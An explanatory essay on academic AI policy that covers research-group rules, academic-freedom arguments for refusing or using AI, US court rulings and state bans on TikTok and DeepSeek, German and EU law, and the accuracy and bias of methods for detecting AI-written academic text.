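*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) treats such differences between laboratories as normal. It describes four types of laboratory, which most value leverage, craftsmanship, trustworthiness or care of data. Those that most value craftsmanship or care of data forbid autonomous AI agents, while the one that most values leverage allows them. All four allow AI for writing code, though three restrict it, so a laboratory head who bans AI completely is stricter than any of them.

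The head's authority covers the laboratory's data and joint papers, but is much weaker over an article that a postdoctoral researcher writes alone about her earlier work. Doctoral students are in between. They need the head's support, and changing supervisors can set them back years, but they are also there to be trained. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), a researcher declines to do either if students use generative AI for their writing. The researcher also asks trainees not to use it for text they will edit together, because the editing is the trainees' chance to learn, but treats code differently because people can test it. This restriction is fairly modest, since it controls how the researcher spends time on other people's drafts, and a student who disagrees can ask someone else to join her committee.

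### Academic freedom as a right to refuse AI

Many scholars cite academic freedom to defend the choice not to use AI. In its 2025 report, the AAUP's committee on AI asked universities to let faculty, staff and students opt out of AI without penalty or extra work. It said teachers should decide whether AI is "detrimental or simply inappropriate" in a given course.

In the committee's survey of members, 15 per cent of respondents said they were required to use AI. Nearly 81 per cent had to use other educational technology, such as the course platform Canvas, parts of which analyse data and make predictions even when the AI is "turned off". In one passage of the report, 40 per cent of respondents say AI has made academic freedom at least somewhat worse, and in another, 20 per cent say AI has made it worse. The lower figure may leave out people who chose "somewhat", but the report doesn't explain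 the difference. Because the survey's response rate was low, we can't infer much from either figure about professors in general.

*AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*, a newsletter essay, argues that no university should require its faculty to use AI. It also argues for room to reject AI "at both the institutional and individual level". Institutional and individual choices can conflict, because a university that rejects AI may take it away from individuals who want it.

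The Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American association of writing teachers, went further on 6 March 2026. Its resolution, published in *2026 Resolutions* (CCCC, 2026), affirms as a matter of academic freedom that students and teachers in writing courses may refuse generative AI altogether, including by not opening an account. The AAUP says teachers may select their materials and set their assignments without an administrator's veto, and CCCC infers that they may also select their technologies. CCCC's future is now in doubt, since *2026 Resolutions* reports a vote to "de-charter" it.

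The inference is sound, but by the same reasoning academic freedom also protects a teacher who chooses ChatGPT. This is the main criticism in *The Trouble with Refusal Rights*, which argues that academic freedom "protects choices, not specific outcomes". On this view, a teacher who leaves AI out of her course is exercising ordinary judgement and needs no special right. The post also expresses doubt that anyone is forcing writing teachers to use AI, because most of the "mandates" in the AAUP's survey seem to be AI features built into software that universities already required.

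The post is right about symmetry but dismisses the threat too quickly. A professional body can sensibly affirm a right before universities start violating it, and some universities already require AI for related tasks. Ansari found that United Arab Emirates University requires its faculty to run AI detectors on students' work. A teacher who thinks detectors are unreliable has a strong academic-freedom case for refusing, since assessing students is part of her job.

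The students' right to refuse is harder to defend on these grounds because it would limit the teacher's right to choose. A teacher whose podcasting assignment depends on AI voice software, for example, would have to design a second assignment for any student who refused, which is manageable in a class of 15 but much less so in a class of 100. The resolution also says teachers should not "police and punish" students' AI use, so it gives little support to a teacher who wants to enforce a ban.

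Daly, in a 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, bases refusal on a right against mental interference, a more fundamental ground than a teacher's professional judgement. Douglas (2024) defends that right in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* by describing interventions on people's minds that seem wrong. He argues that the right fully accounts for this wrong, unlike five other explanations.

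Even if Douglas is right, it would take much more argument to establish a right to refuse a chatbot. Universities regularly influence how their staff think by making them attend seminars and read reports, and this doesn't usually violate anyone's mind. The argument is more plausible against software that can't be switched off and keeps inserting suggestions while a scholar writes.

Conscience is another possible basis, and a writer named Reid defended the resolution on that ground. In response, *Conscience Is Not One-Sided* agrees that no institution should demand that all faculty use AI, but considers Reid's argument incomplete because conscience can also favour using it. A doctor who believes that AI would help her find a treatment sooner may feel as obliged to use it as Reid feels to refuse.

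### Banning AI from one's own classroom

A teacher who bans AI in her course restricts her students as well as herself. Academic freedom still gives her good grounds for the ban, because she is responsible for what the course teaches and for the marks. *How to Justify an AI Ban in Your Classroom*, a guest post on Daily Nous, defends a blanket ban as simple and clear. The author accepts that other instructors may experiment with AI, writing, "I'm not creating national policy here".

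*Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, a Dutch open letter of 27 June 2025, asks for something like national policy. It calls on universities to ban AI for student assignments, as they ban essay mills, and to resist AI in their own software. It also asks them to "fortify our academic freedom as university staff to enforce these principles and standards" in classrooms and research. By July 2026 the letter had 2,078 signatures, and Radboud University's board had not replied.

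Academic freedom can support the request about one's own classroom, but not a ban in every classroom. A lecturer who wants her students to compare an AI essay with their own could not assign this if her university banned AI as the letter asks. The signatories could argue that AI harms students so much that the faculty should collectively protect them from it, as it does from essay mills. That may be a good argument, but it depends on evidence about learning, and acting on it would limit the individual lecturer's academic freedom. Two weeks after the letter, a counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asked the same universities to keep AI and denied that it stops people from working independently.

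Telescoper, a blogger who teaches at Maynooth University in Ireland and signed the first letter, shows how easily a teacher can move from one claim to the other. Telescoper counts only supervised work towards the grade and bans phones and laptops from tests, but lets students check their practice exercises with ChatGPT. These are one teacher's choices about assessment. But Telescoper also calls for university-wide regulations, because the blogger thinks unsupervised assessment has failed across many disciplines.

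In April 2026, the University of Michigan Faculty Senate passed *A Call for GenAI-Free Zones*, a motion about teaching that is less restrictive than its title suggests. It does not ban AI across the campus. It asks for software that would let instructors block AI during some work "if they so choose", more supervised exam rooms, and residential communities where students could volunteer to live without easy access to AI.

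The motion passed by 1,711 votes to 356, with 269 abstentions, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Motions Vote Results* (2026). Turnout was 30.1 per cent of 7,753 members, so about 22 per cent of the whole Senate voted yes. People who feel strongly about AI were probably more likely to vote, though the ballot also covered childcare and tuition support. The result shows that voters strongly supported giving teachers control. It doesn't show that most Michigan faculty want a ban, or what they think about AI use in research.

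The motion doesn't mention academic freedom but would mostly preserve it, because teachers who want to use AI could keep using it. The exception is a compulsory training module on the questions AI raises, including the "damages that GenAI portends". A professor who thinks AI's benefits outweigh its harms might fairly object to a required course based on the opposite view.

### Can one principle support both claims?

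Academic freedom can protect both scholars who use AI and scholars who refuse it, if it means that each decides whether to use AI in the work she is responsible for, within professional standards, the law and other people's rights. On that principle, a scholar can't claim the freedom to refuse AI while denying her colleagues the freedom to use it. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) makes this distinction in defending an open letter by educators who refuse AI, stressing that they claim a personal right and don't ask to impose their refusal on colleagues or students.

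Some critics of AI would reject the symmetry between using AI and refusing it. They could argue that using it harms other people, such as writers whose text developers took, while refusing it harms nobody. If so, using AI needs a justification that refusing it does not. But this argument is about other people's rights, so it depends on the evidence for those harms, and calling it academic freedom does not strengthen it. Refusing to use AI can also harm others, for example if patients wait longer for a result.

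*Manifesto for a Human(e) Future* (2026), by a small group mostly at the University of Regina in Canada, shows that a right to refuse AI can be consistent with a prohibition on some uses of it. Its signatories claim a right to work without generative AI, and they would forbid anyone from entering student papers, manuscripts under review or other people's intellectual property into it. The signatories clearly hope the epidemiologist won't give a chatbot her own draft, but the prohibition would still let her, because it only protects other people's work.

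The AAUP committee's position needs a similar distinction. The committee wants people to be able to opt out of AI, but also wants universities to prohibit any technology that threatens academic freedom. A prohibition makes sense for a tool that monitors professors, because letting some of them opt in does little to protect colleagues whom it also records, but an opt-out is enough for a chatbot that a professor opens when she wants to. Britt Paris, who chairs the committee, seems to accept this. In *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026), she describes a union contract proposal at Rutgers University that would give staff more control over the technology they work with. She says the union isn't concerned with whether someone clears an inbox with Copilot or does research on small, locally run models.

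The principle is least helpful when scholars share the work. If the epidemiologist wants to sort the notes with an LLM and her co-author refuses to put his name to the result, both are within their rights. Neither can invoke academic freedom to overrule the other, so they have to agree on a method or write separate papers.

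## What have courts decided about limits on researchers' tools?

No court appears to have ruled on a ban on AI in research. Students accused of using AI have sued their universities, but those cases are mostly about proof and fair procedure. The closest rulings concern American states' restrictions on TikTok and sexually explicit websites on state-owned computers. Professors lost both cases, but the courts gave different reasons, so the rulings would apply differently to AI.

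### The Texas TikTok case

In December 2022, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas state agencies, including public universities, to ban TikTok from their devices and networks. He feared that the Chinese Communist Party would use the app to spy on Texans. A state law followed in June 2023, according to the University of Houston System's *Prohibited Technologies and Covered Applications*. The ban also covered personal devices that employees used for state business.

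Jacqueline Vickery, a professor at the University of North Texas, studies how young people use social media for learning and activism. In a declaration quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Asks Court to Rule Quickly on Researchers Challenge to Texas*, she said the ban had forced her to "abandon or suspend research projects" and change her courses, and had limited her part in peer review.

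The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sued in July 2023 on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, to which Vickery belongs. The coalition challenged the ban only as it applied to public university faculty, according to the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*. It argued that the ban violated their First Amendment right to teach and do research, and asked the court to exempt its members until Texas gave them an adequate way to use TikTok for their work.

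Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case on 11 December 2023. He treated the ban as Texas managing its own property. The coalition had wanted him to treat it as a restraint on public employees' speech, which would have required Texas to give a stronger justification. He considered state devices and networks a nonpublic forum, meaning property that the government has not opened for public communication. The government may restrict speech there if the restriction is reasonable for the property's purpose and does not target a viewpoint.

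The ban passed both tests, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas's Ban on TikTok Use by Government Employees on Government Computers Upheld*. It applied to all state employees, whatever they wanted to say. Texas had cited concerns about data, and professors could still use TikTok on their own devices and networks. Pitman accepted that the ban stopped some faculty from using state equipment to study TikTok, but held that a restriction of this kind "need only be reasonable". The coalition objected that Texas had not banned other social media, but he counted this in the state's favour because it made the ban narrower.

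The security expert Bruce Schneier had filed two declarations calling the ban ineffective, unnecessary and even counterproductive. The Knight First Amendment Institute complained that the ruling did not engage with them. The complaint seems partly justified. Under Pitman's test, it hardly mattered whether Texas could have protected its data better, but a ban that did not protect data at all would surely be harder to call reasonable.

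### Does academic freedom belong to the professor or the university?

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit gave states broader power over professors in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000). Virginia had barred state employees from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers unless the head of their agency approved it in writing for a genuine research project or other official work. Six professors at public colleges sued, although none had asked for permission and the record contained no refusals. They won in district court but lost on appeal by eight votes to four.

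Seven of the eight judges held that the First Amendment protects a public employee's speech only when she speaks as a citizen on a matter of public concern. They reasoned that a professor who looks something up for her research is doing her job, and the state may tell its employees how to do their jobs. The professors argued that academic freedom gave them an additional right. These judges answered that if the Constitution gives academic freedom any protection beyond the rights every citizen has, the right "inheres in the University, not in individual professors".

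The judges reached this conclusion by rereading the Supreme Court's cases. The Court had often praised academic freedom but had never struck down a state regulation for violating it. One of the best-known passages, from a 1957 opinion by Justice Frankfurter, lists four essential freedoms "of a university", including the freedom to decide who may teach and what may be taught. The judges regarded the AAUP's broader definition as a professional norm without legal force.

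On this view, the Constitution protects at most the university's autonomy. If the epidemiologist's public university banned chatbots, it would be exercising its right to academic freedom, and she would have no constitutional right of her own to invoke against the ban.

In *Urofsky v. Gilmore*, Chief Judge Wilkinson agreed with the result but not the court's reasoning. He thought that academic inquiry is a matter of public concern, and that the law was constitutional because universities could waive it for "all bona fide research projects". A ban without a research exception might therefore have failed his test.

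*Urofsky* binds federal courts in only five states, including Virginia and North Carolina. The AAUP counts at least six federal appeals courts that recognise an individual professor's right to academic freedom, and says two of them have extended it to research. The AAUP supported the professors in *Urofsky*, so its reading of the other cases may be generous. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers and Knight Institute Challenge Constitutionality of Texas TikTok Ban*, the Supreme Court has not fully resolved what protection public university faculty have.

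The First Amendment binds only the government, as the AAUP notes, so a professor at a private university has to rely on her contract or the faculty handbook. She also can't use the First Amendment against a private publisher that rejects AI-written papers.

### When a rule reaches personal devices

Pitman's ruling rests on the state's ownership of its equipment, while *Urofsky* rests on its position as an employer. When a professor works on her own laptop at home, the state is no longer managing its property, so Pitman's argument doesn't apply. He distinguished the Texas ban from one in Montana that also covered private property, which another federal court had blocked while the case continued. The employment argument could still apply, because research is part of her job wherever she does it. The Virginia law left employees free to use their own computers, so the Fourth Circuit didn't have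 to decide that question.

Texas universities now restrict what employees may have on their personal devices. Under the University of Texas System's *UTS 200 Prohibited Technology*, a November 2024 policy, employees may not have TikTok or other listed technology on any device they use for state business, even outside working hours. Violators can be dismissed. Employees may still use the apps on a separate device, but UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* defines university business as all work related to the university, explicitly including research. Read literally, that definition extends the ban to a second phone that a professor buys to study TikTok for her research.

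Pitman upheld the ban partly because faculty had other ways to access TikTok. If a university blocks researchers from using them, a professor who sued would have a considerably better case than the coalition had.

### When a rule reaches published work

A rule about what scholars may publish is harder to defend as management of equipment. In 2011 the Fourth Circuit held that columns and speeches by Mike Adams, a professor at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, were protected private speech, according to the History News Network's *An Important Victory for Academic Freedom (UNC-Wilmington)* (2011). A lower court had treated them as part of his university duties and therefore as unprotected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Loss for Academic Freedom in the Fourth Circuit* reports that the same court later ruled two to one against a statistics professor who had criticised his programme in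 departmental emails and meetings. Professors seem to have more protection when they publish for outsiders than when they speak to colleagues at work.

A ban on AI-written text in journal articles would be unusual because it would restrict published work without targeting a topic or an opinion, since an author could make the same argument in her own words. A public university would probably defend the ban as an instruction about how employees do their jobs. That defence would be strongest in the Fourth Circuit, although even there a professor could cite the Adams ruling against it. If the university banned only articles that praise AI, it would be targeting a viewpoint, which even the lenient test for nonpublic forums forbids.

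Some universities combine the two kinds of restriction. *Kentucky Tech Policy Aims to Restrict Political Activity* (Whitford, 2026) describes a draft policy at the University of Kentucky that would forbid "political activity of any type" on university technology, including its Wi-Fi. The university owns the equipment, as Texas did, but the policy would restrict what people say with it. In Texas, the AAUP and four professors are suing over a Texas A&M policy that restricts teaching about race, gender and sexual orientation (ACLU of Texas, *American Association of University Professors, et al. vs. Albritton, et al*, 2026). A ruling could clarify individual professors' rights in Texas, though it may have little bearing on limits on tools.

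### Bans on DeepSeek

The state bans closest to the TikTok case concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a chatbot and publishes models anyone can download. Texas announced its ban on 31 January 2025, and by August more than a dozen states had banned DeepSeek from state equipment, according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). Virginia's order covers state and university equipment and any device connected to a state network (James Madison University's *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (2025)). A professor at James Madison who uses the chatbot on her own laptop would break the rule on campus Wi-Fi but apparently not at home.

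A court that followed Pitman would probably uphold a ban like Virginia's, which applies to the state's own equipment and networks, is based on concerns about data, and does not restrict private use.

The argument about data is much weaker for a downloaded model, which can run without an internet connection. Texas had not clarified whether its ban covered the downloadable model, but McLarty (2025), in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, told the Texas A&M University System to presume that it did. The system's institutions have to block the model on their own computers and forbid its use on personal devices during state business. The state could also argue that a model might write insecure code or give slanted answers, and a judge who asks only whether the ban is reasonable might accept those reasons.

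Several public universities exempt research. The table compares the rules at Houston and Idaho with those in the Texas A&M University System's *TAMUS prohibited technologies plan memo* and a State University of New York (SUNY) memo.

| University | Research that can qualify | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University System | Projects for which the technology is "critical", with an approved plan to protect data and networks | The head of the institution, who can't delegate the decision |
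| University of Houston System | Use as part of the researcher's field of study, on a device kept only for that purpose | The chancellor or the university's president |
| SUNY | "Legitimate research purposes" | The head of research and the head of information security |
| University of Idaho | Case by case | The information security office |

These exceptions suit people who study DeepSeek better than people who merely want to use it. A political scientist testing how the model answers questions about Tiananmen Square can't substitute another model. The epidemiologist would struggle to show that DeepSeek is critical to sorting her notes, because she could use another model. She might do better at SUNY, where she needs only a legitimate research purpose. In Texas, even the political scientist has to persuade a university president, who may have little time for such requests and some reason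 to avoid displeasing the governor.

Texas is stricter about TikTok than about DeepSeek. State law allows exceptions for TikTok only for law enforcement and information security, while DeepSeek is on a separate list that allows exceptions for research, according to the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs*. A colleague of Vickery's who studies Chinese chatbots could therefore apply for an exception, but Vickery still couldn't. Pitman's ruling didn't require either exception, so a university could presumably withdraw the one for DeepSeek. Under Wilkinson's reasoning in *Urofsky*, withdrawing it could make the ban unconstitutional.

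The University of Idaho restricted access to DeepSeek's services across its networks because of a funder's rules. Its *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (2025) explains that the US Department of Energy prohibits DeepSeek, including the downloadable models, on the department's own devices and on equipment bought with its money. Researchers with no funding from the department lost access too, though an exception for them would be easy to justify.

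Texas also added Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, StepFun, Baidu and Baichuan, among others, to its list of banned developers in January 2026 (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026)). Several of these companies publish leading open models. If Texas A&M reads the new entries as broadly as it read "DeepSeek", its researchers will lose many of the models they could otherwise archive and rerun, which could make their work harder to reproduce.

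### The German test

German scholars have firmer protection. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1973 that the freedom of research in Article 5(3) of the constitution covers the choice of question and the principles of method. The right belongs to individual scholars as well as to universities and their faculties, so a German court would have to weigh the epidemiologist's freedom against the university's and could not dismiss her claim the way the Fourth Circuit did.

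The article also contains no clause that lets ordinary laws limit research. A limit has to protect something else in the constitution, such as patients' control over their data, and it must be proportionate. A court asks four things about it:

1. Does it serve a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a milder measure work equally well?
4. Is the burden reasonable in view of the benefit?

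A rule against pasting patient notes into a public chatbot should pass easily. If the university also banned offline models on the hospital's own computers for the same reason, that ban would probably fail the third question, because allowing them would protect patients just as well. These are predictions, since no German court seems to have applied the test to an AI ban in research. Pitman did not have to ask the third question, because under American law a restriction on a nonpublic forum can be reasonable even when a milder one would do.

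Friedl explains in the June 2026 legal bulletin of DFN, the German research network, that freedom of research prevents the state from prescribing in full detail how scholars must work. Germany therefore has no "research act" and no statute on the substance of AI use in research. Universities regulate it more indirectly, mainly through doctoral rules, which faculties usually write.

Those rules vary widely. The law faculty at Humboldt University in Berlin forbids AI-generated text in doctoral theses, except for help with spelling, grammar and punctuation. Medical candidates at Bochum must declare under oath whether they used generative AI and whether their supervisor explicitly allowed it. The law faculty at LMU Munich doesn't mention AI but requires an "independent" achievement, and Friedl finds it unclear which uses of AI that excludes.

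Humboldt's ban is easier to justify than a similar ban on professors' articles, because a doctorate certifies what the candidate can do and the faculty has to treat candidates equally. Candidates also remain free to publish other work they wrote with AI. Friedl nevertheless questions how realistic such rules are now that many people use AI every day. He thinks more permissive rules could become more popular, perhaps just because breaches are hard to prove. He would prefer each discipline to decide democratically how it wants to do research.

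### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act exempts some research from its rules, but the exemption doesn't give researchers a right to use AI. It covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Hoeren (2025), in *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen*, a legal opinion for German universities, interprets it narrowly. If the epidemiologist builds a model only to sort notes for one study, the Act doesn't apply to it. If the hospital might later use the model on its wards, the exemption is lost. She may still develop the model, but the Act's duties begin once she puts it to its intended use, even if she uses it only for research at first.

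An ordinary chatbot doesn't qualify for the exemption either, because its developer didn't make it solely for research. Even so, the Act doesn't forbid researchers to use one or require universities to ban chatbots. According to Hoeren, a university that gives its staff AI tools for their work must make sure they understand how the tools work and what the risks are. Administrators can therefore cite the Act as a reason to train researchers. The exemption only releases researchers from duties under the Act, so it doesn't help those whose university has banned chatbots.

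## How reliably can AI use in academic work be detected?

Researchers can estimate reasonably well how much AI-written text a journal published in a given year by comparing its vocabulary with that of older papers. It is harder to determine whether someone used AI on a particular paper. AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a given text, have improved a great deal since 2023, and the best ones rarely flag text that a person wrote unaided. But they can't distinguish uses of AI that the rules allow from those they prohibit, and they can't detect its use for anything other than writing.

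### How much of a collection AI wrote

A population estimate gives the amount of AI-written text in a large collection without identifying any single author. One common method, the mixture estimate, comes from Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, who wanted to know how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences was AI-written. They considered detectors too unstable to classify each review and count the results, so they estimated the total directly. The method has four steps:

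1. Collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, and have an LLM produce counterparts to them.
2. Count how often each word appears in the human texts and in the AI texts. These frequencies give the probability of any sentence *x* as human writing, p_human(x), and as AI writing, p_AI(x).
3. Treat the new collection as a mixture of (1 − α) human text and α AI text.
4. Choose the α between 0 and 1 that maximises

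Σ log[(1 − α)·p_human(x) + α·p_AI(x)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the collection.

Suppose we track one word, which appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 21 per cent of AI sentences. If 5 per cent of the sentences in a new collection contain it, the best estimate of α, the share of sentences written by AI, is (5 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 0.2. The real method uses many words at once.

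According to Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, the method's error stayed below 3.5 per cent in earlier test cases. Its estimates still depend on which LLM and prompt produced the AI samples. Two teams that made different choices estimated 18 and 35 per cent for the same set of computer-science abstracts from early 2024.

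A field's ordinary style can also inflate the estimate. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the estimate should have been close to zero. It averaged 4.4 per cent across their groups of countries and fields, and was 17 per cent in economics and management, where ordinary writing apparently already resembled AI text. When Wu and Yao gave each field in each country its own reference vocabulary, the average hardly changed, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. A rise over time within one field is therefore better evidence of AI use than a difference between fields.

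### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for AI-assisted writing without AI-written samples. They looked for style words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release and found 379, including "delves", "potential" and "these". In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied an improved version to the full text of 1.2 million biomedical papers.

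Their calculation for "these" is easy to follow. From the trend between 2018 and 2022, they expected 33 per cent of abstracts to contain the word in December 2025. In fact 50 per cent did. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected one, the share of abstracts with AI help is at least

(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = 0.17/0.67 ≈ 25 per cent.

The true share must be higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and her colleagues then counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, as nearly every AI-assisted paper should. By this measure, 89 per cent of papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025.

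The 89 per cent is a share of papers, so it is not comparable with α, which is a share of the text. A paper counts even if its author only had a chatbot tidy one paragraph. In passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that scholars' vocabulary would have continued on its earlier path without AI. People may pick up words that chatbots use often from reading, or avoid them so as not to look suspicious. In a simulation, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of the true share, but a simulation can't test that assumption. The result is at least plausible, since more than 70 per cent of researchers in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for help with writing.

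Neither method can show that a particular author used AI. About 33 of every 50 abstracts that contain "these" would have contained it without AI, and the count doesn't show which ones. Even where an estimated 89 per cent of authors used AI, an editor who accused every author would wrongly accuse about one in nine. The editor also wouldn't know who had broken a rule, because most journals allow AI if authors disclose it. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, which applies the mixture estimate to 5.2 million papers, acknowledges that the estimate holds only for groups and can't distinguish polishing from drafting.

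### How AI detectors work

An AI detector gives a single text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. They use a language model to calculate the probability of each word given the words before it, and then the average surprise over all *N* words:

−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁).

Some detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is how hard its words are for a language model to predict. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on large numbers of human and AI texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on predictability and how much it varies across a text, while two competitors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained classifiers.

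Raising a detector's threshold lowers its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, but also its sensitivity, the share of AI texts it catches. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate before comparing detectors at that rate. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably.

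### How accurate the best detectors are

Early detectors were poor. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, OpenAI launched one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, and withdrew it within six months. The leading commercial detectors have performed much better in tests since 2025, at least on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI.

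| Test | Material | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 human passages (news, blogs, novels, reviews, résumés) and AI counterparts | Pangram 0–0.8%, GPTZero 0–2.4%, Originality.ai 0–2.2%, depending on genre | Pangram 0–2%, GPTZero 0–7%, Originality.ai 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 human passages (blogs, fiction, science) and 297 from simple AI prompts | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | 1% or less for all three |
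| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews from computer-science conferences, human and fully AI-written | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1% | Pangram 1.7%, GPTZero 4.2% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 human abstracts, and 400 abstracts rewritten by each of 23 LLM versions | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5–79.8%, depending on the LLM version |

The first test slightly overstates the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold to suit their own sample, which contained no academic papers. The third test is from *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026). Its human-written reviews date from 2017 or earlier and have long been public, so developers may have trained the detectors on them.

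The fourth test is the most relevant to research, and its results are much more mixed. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had LLMs rewrite abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract out of 5,000. But it classified 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and almost four in five of those by the newest model in the test. It also missed 45 per cent of rewrites in the health sciences but only 27 per cent in the social sciences, so the epidemiologist would be more likely to go undetected than a sociologist who did the same thing.

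Epoch AI tested the same version of Pangram, and it caught every scientific passage that an LLM wrote from a simple prompt. The results probably differ because Nakajima and Mizuno's LLMs started from a scholar's abstract, while Epoch AI's wrote from scratch. Abstracts are also shorter than Epoch AI's 500-word passages, which gives a detector less evidence. Authors probably ask for rewrites more often than for whole papers, so Nakajima and Mizuno's lower detection rate may be closer to what journals would get.

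Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see how quickly they go out of date. A detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 27 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites, while one trained on GPT-5's rewrites caught nearly all. Running 23 detectors side by side, one for each LLM version, solved that problem but flagged 12 per cent of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version they had tested. An accuracy figure therefore needs a date and a list of the LLMs it covers.

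People can also deliberately evade detectors. When Epoch AI made its AI text harder to detect, all three products missed roughly a quarter of the scientific passages.

The false positive rate depends partly on which labels an institution acts on. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for the "AI" label on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" labels also counted and less confidence was required.

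### Are detectors biased against second-language writers?

The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written, but only 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The Chinese students used a more limited vocabulary, which made their essays more predictable.

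More recent work suggests that bias against non-native writers depends on the detector and the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared essays by native and non-native writers of Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector, one of them commercial. The non-native writers' grammatical mistakes made their text less predictable, which outweighed the effect of their smaller vocabulary.

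*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and after correction by a professional editor. On the documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 17 to 8 per cent and raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent, although both were given text written and edited by the same people. A university that picks a free detector could therefore get almost any false positive rate. The study didn't test commercial products.

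Some evidence suggests that commercial detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI output. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk*, tested letters to a dermatology journal by authors in China, Korea, Japan and the United States. The detectors classified 97 to 100 per cent of the original letters as human. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that an American address doesn't show that someone grew up speaking English. This makes the comparison between the groups unreliable, but it doesn't change how few letters were wrongly flagged overall.

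Researchers have paid less attention to other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from autism forums on Reddit and 1.5 per cent of posts from general ones. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current products.

Second-language writers face another risk even if a detector is unbiased. Holzwarth and her colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of 2025 papers from countries without an English-speaking majority had AI help, against 37 per cent from countries with one. Where the rules allow authors to polish their English with AI, second-language writers will do so more often, and detectors are least accurate on polished text.

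### Why detectors can't separate polishing from drafting

Many rules allow AI to correct or polish a text but not to write it. To test whether such a rule could be enforced on peer reviewers, Saha and colleagues assembled 50,156 reviews with different amounts of AI help. For the polished ones, they told an LLM to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of a human review without changing its content, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1 and 3.4 per cent of these polished reviews "AI", although reviewers who used AI this way would have obeyed the rule.

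Other tests give far higher figures. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT polish the dermatology letters, the detectors flagged 75 to 85 per cent of them. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015 but 64 per cent of their improved versions, while GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of the improved versions.

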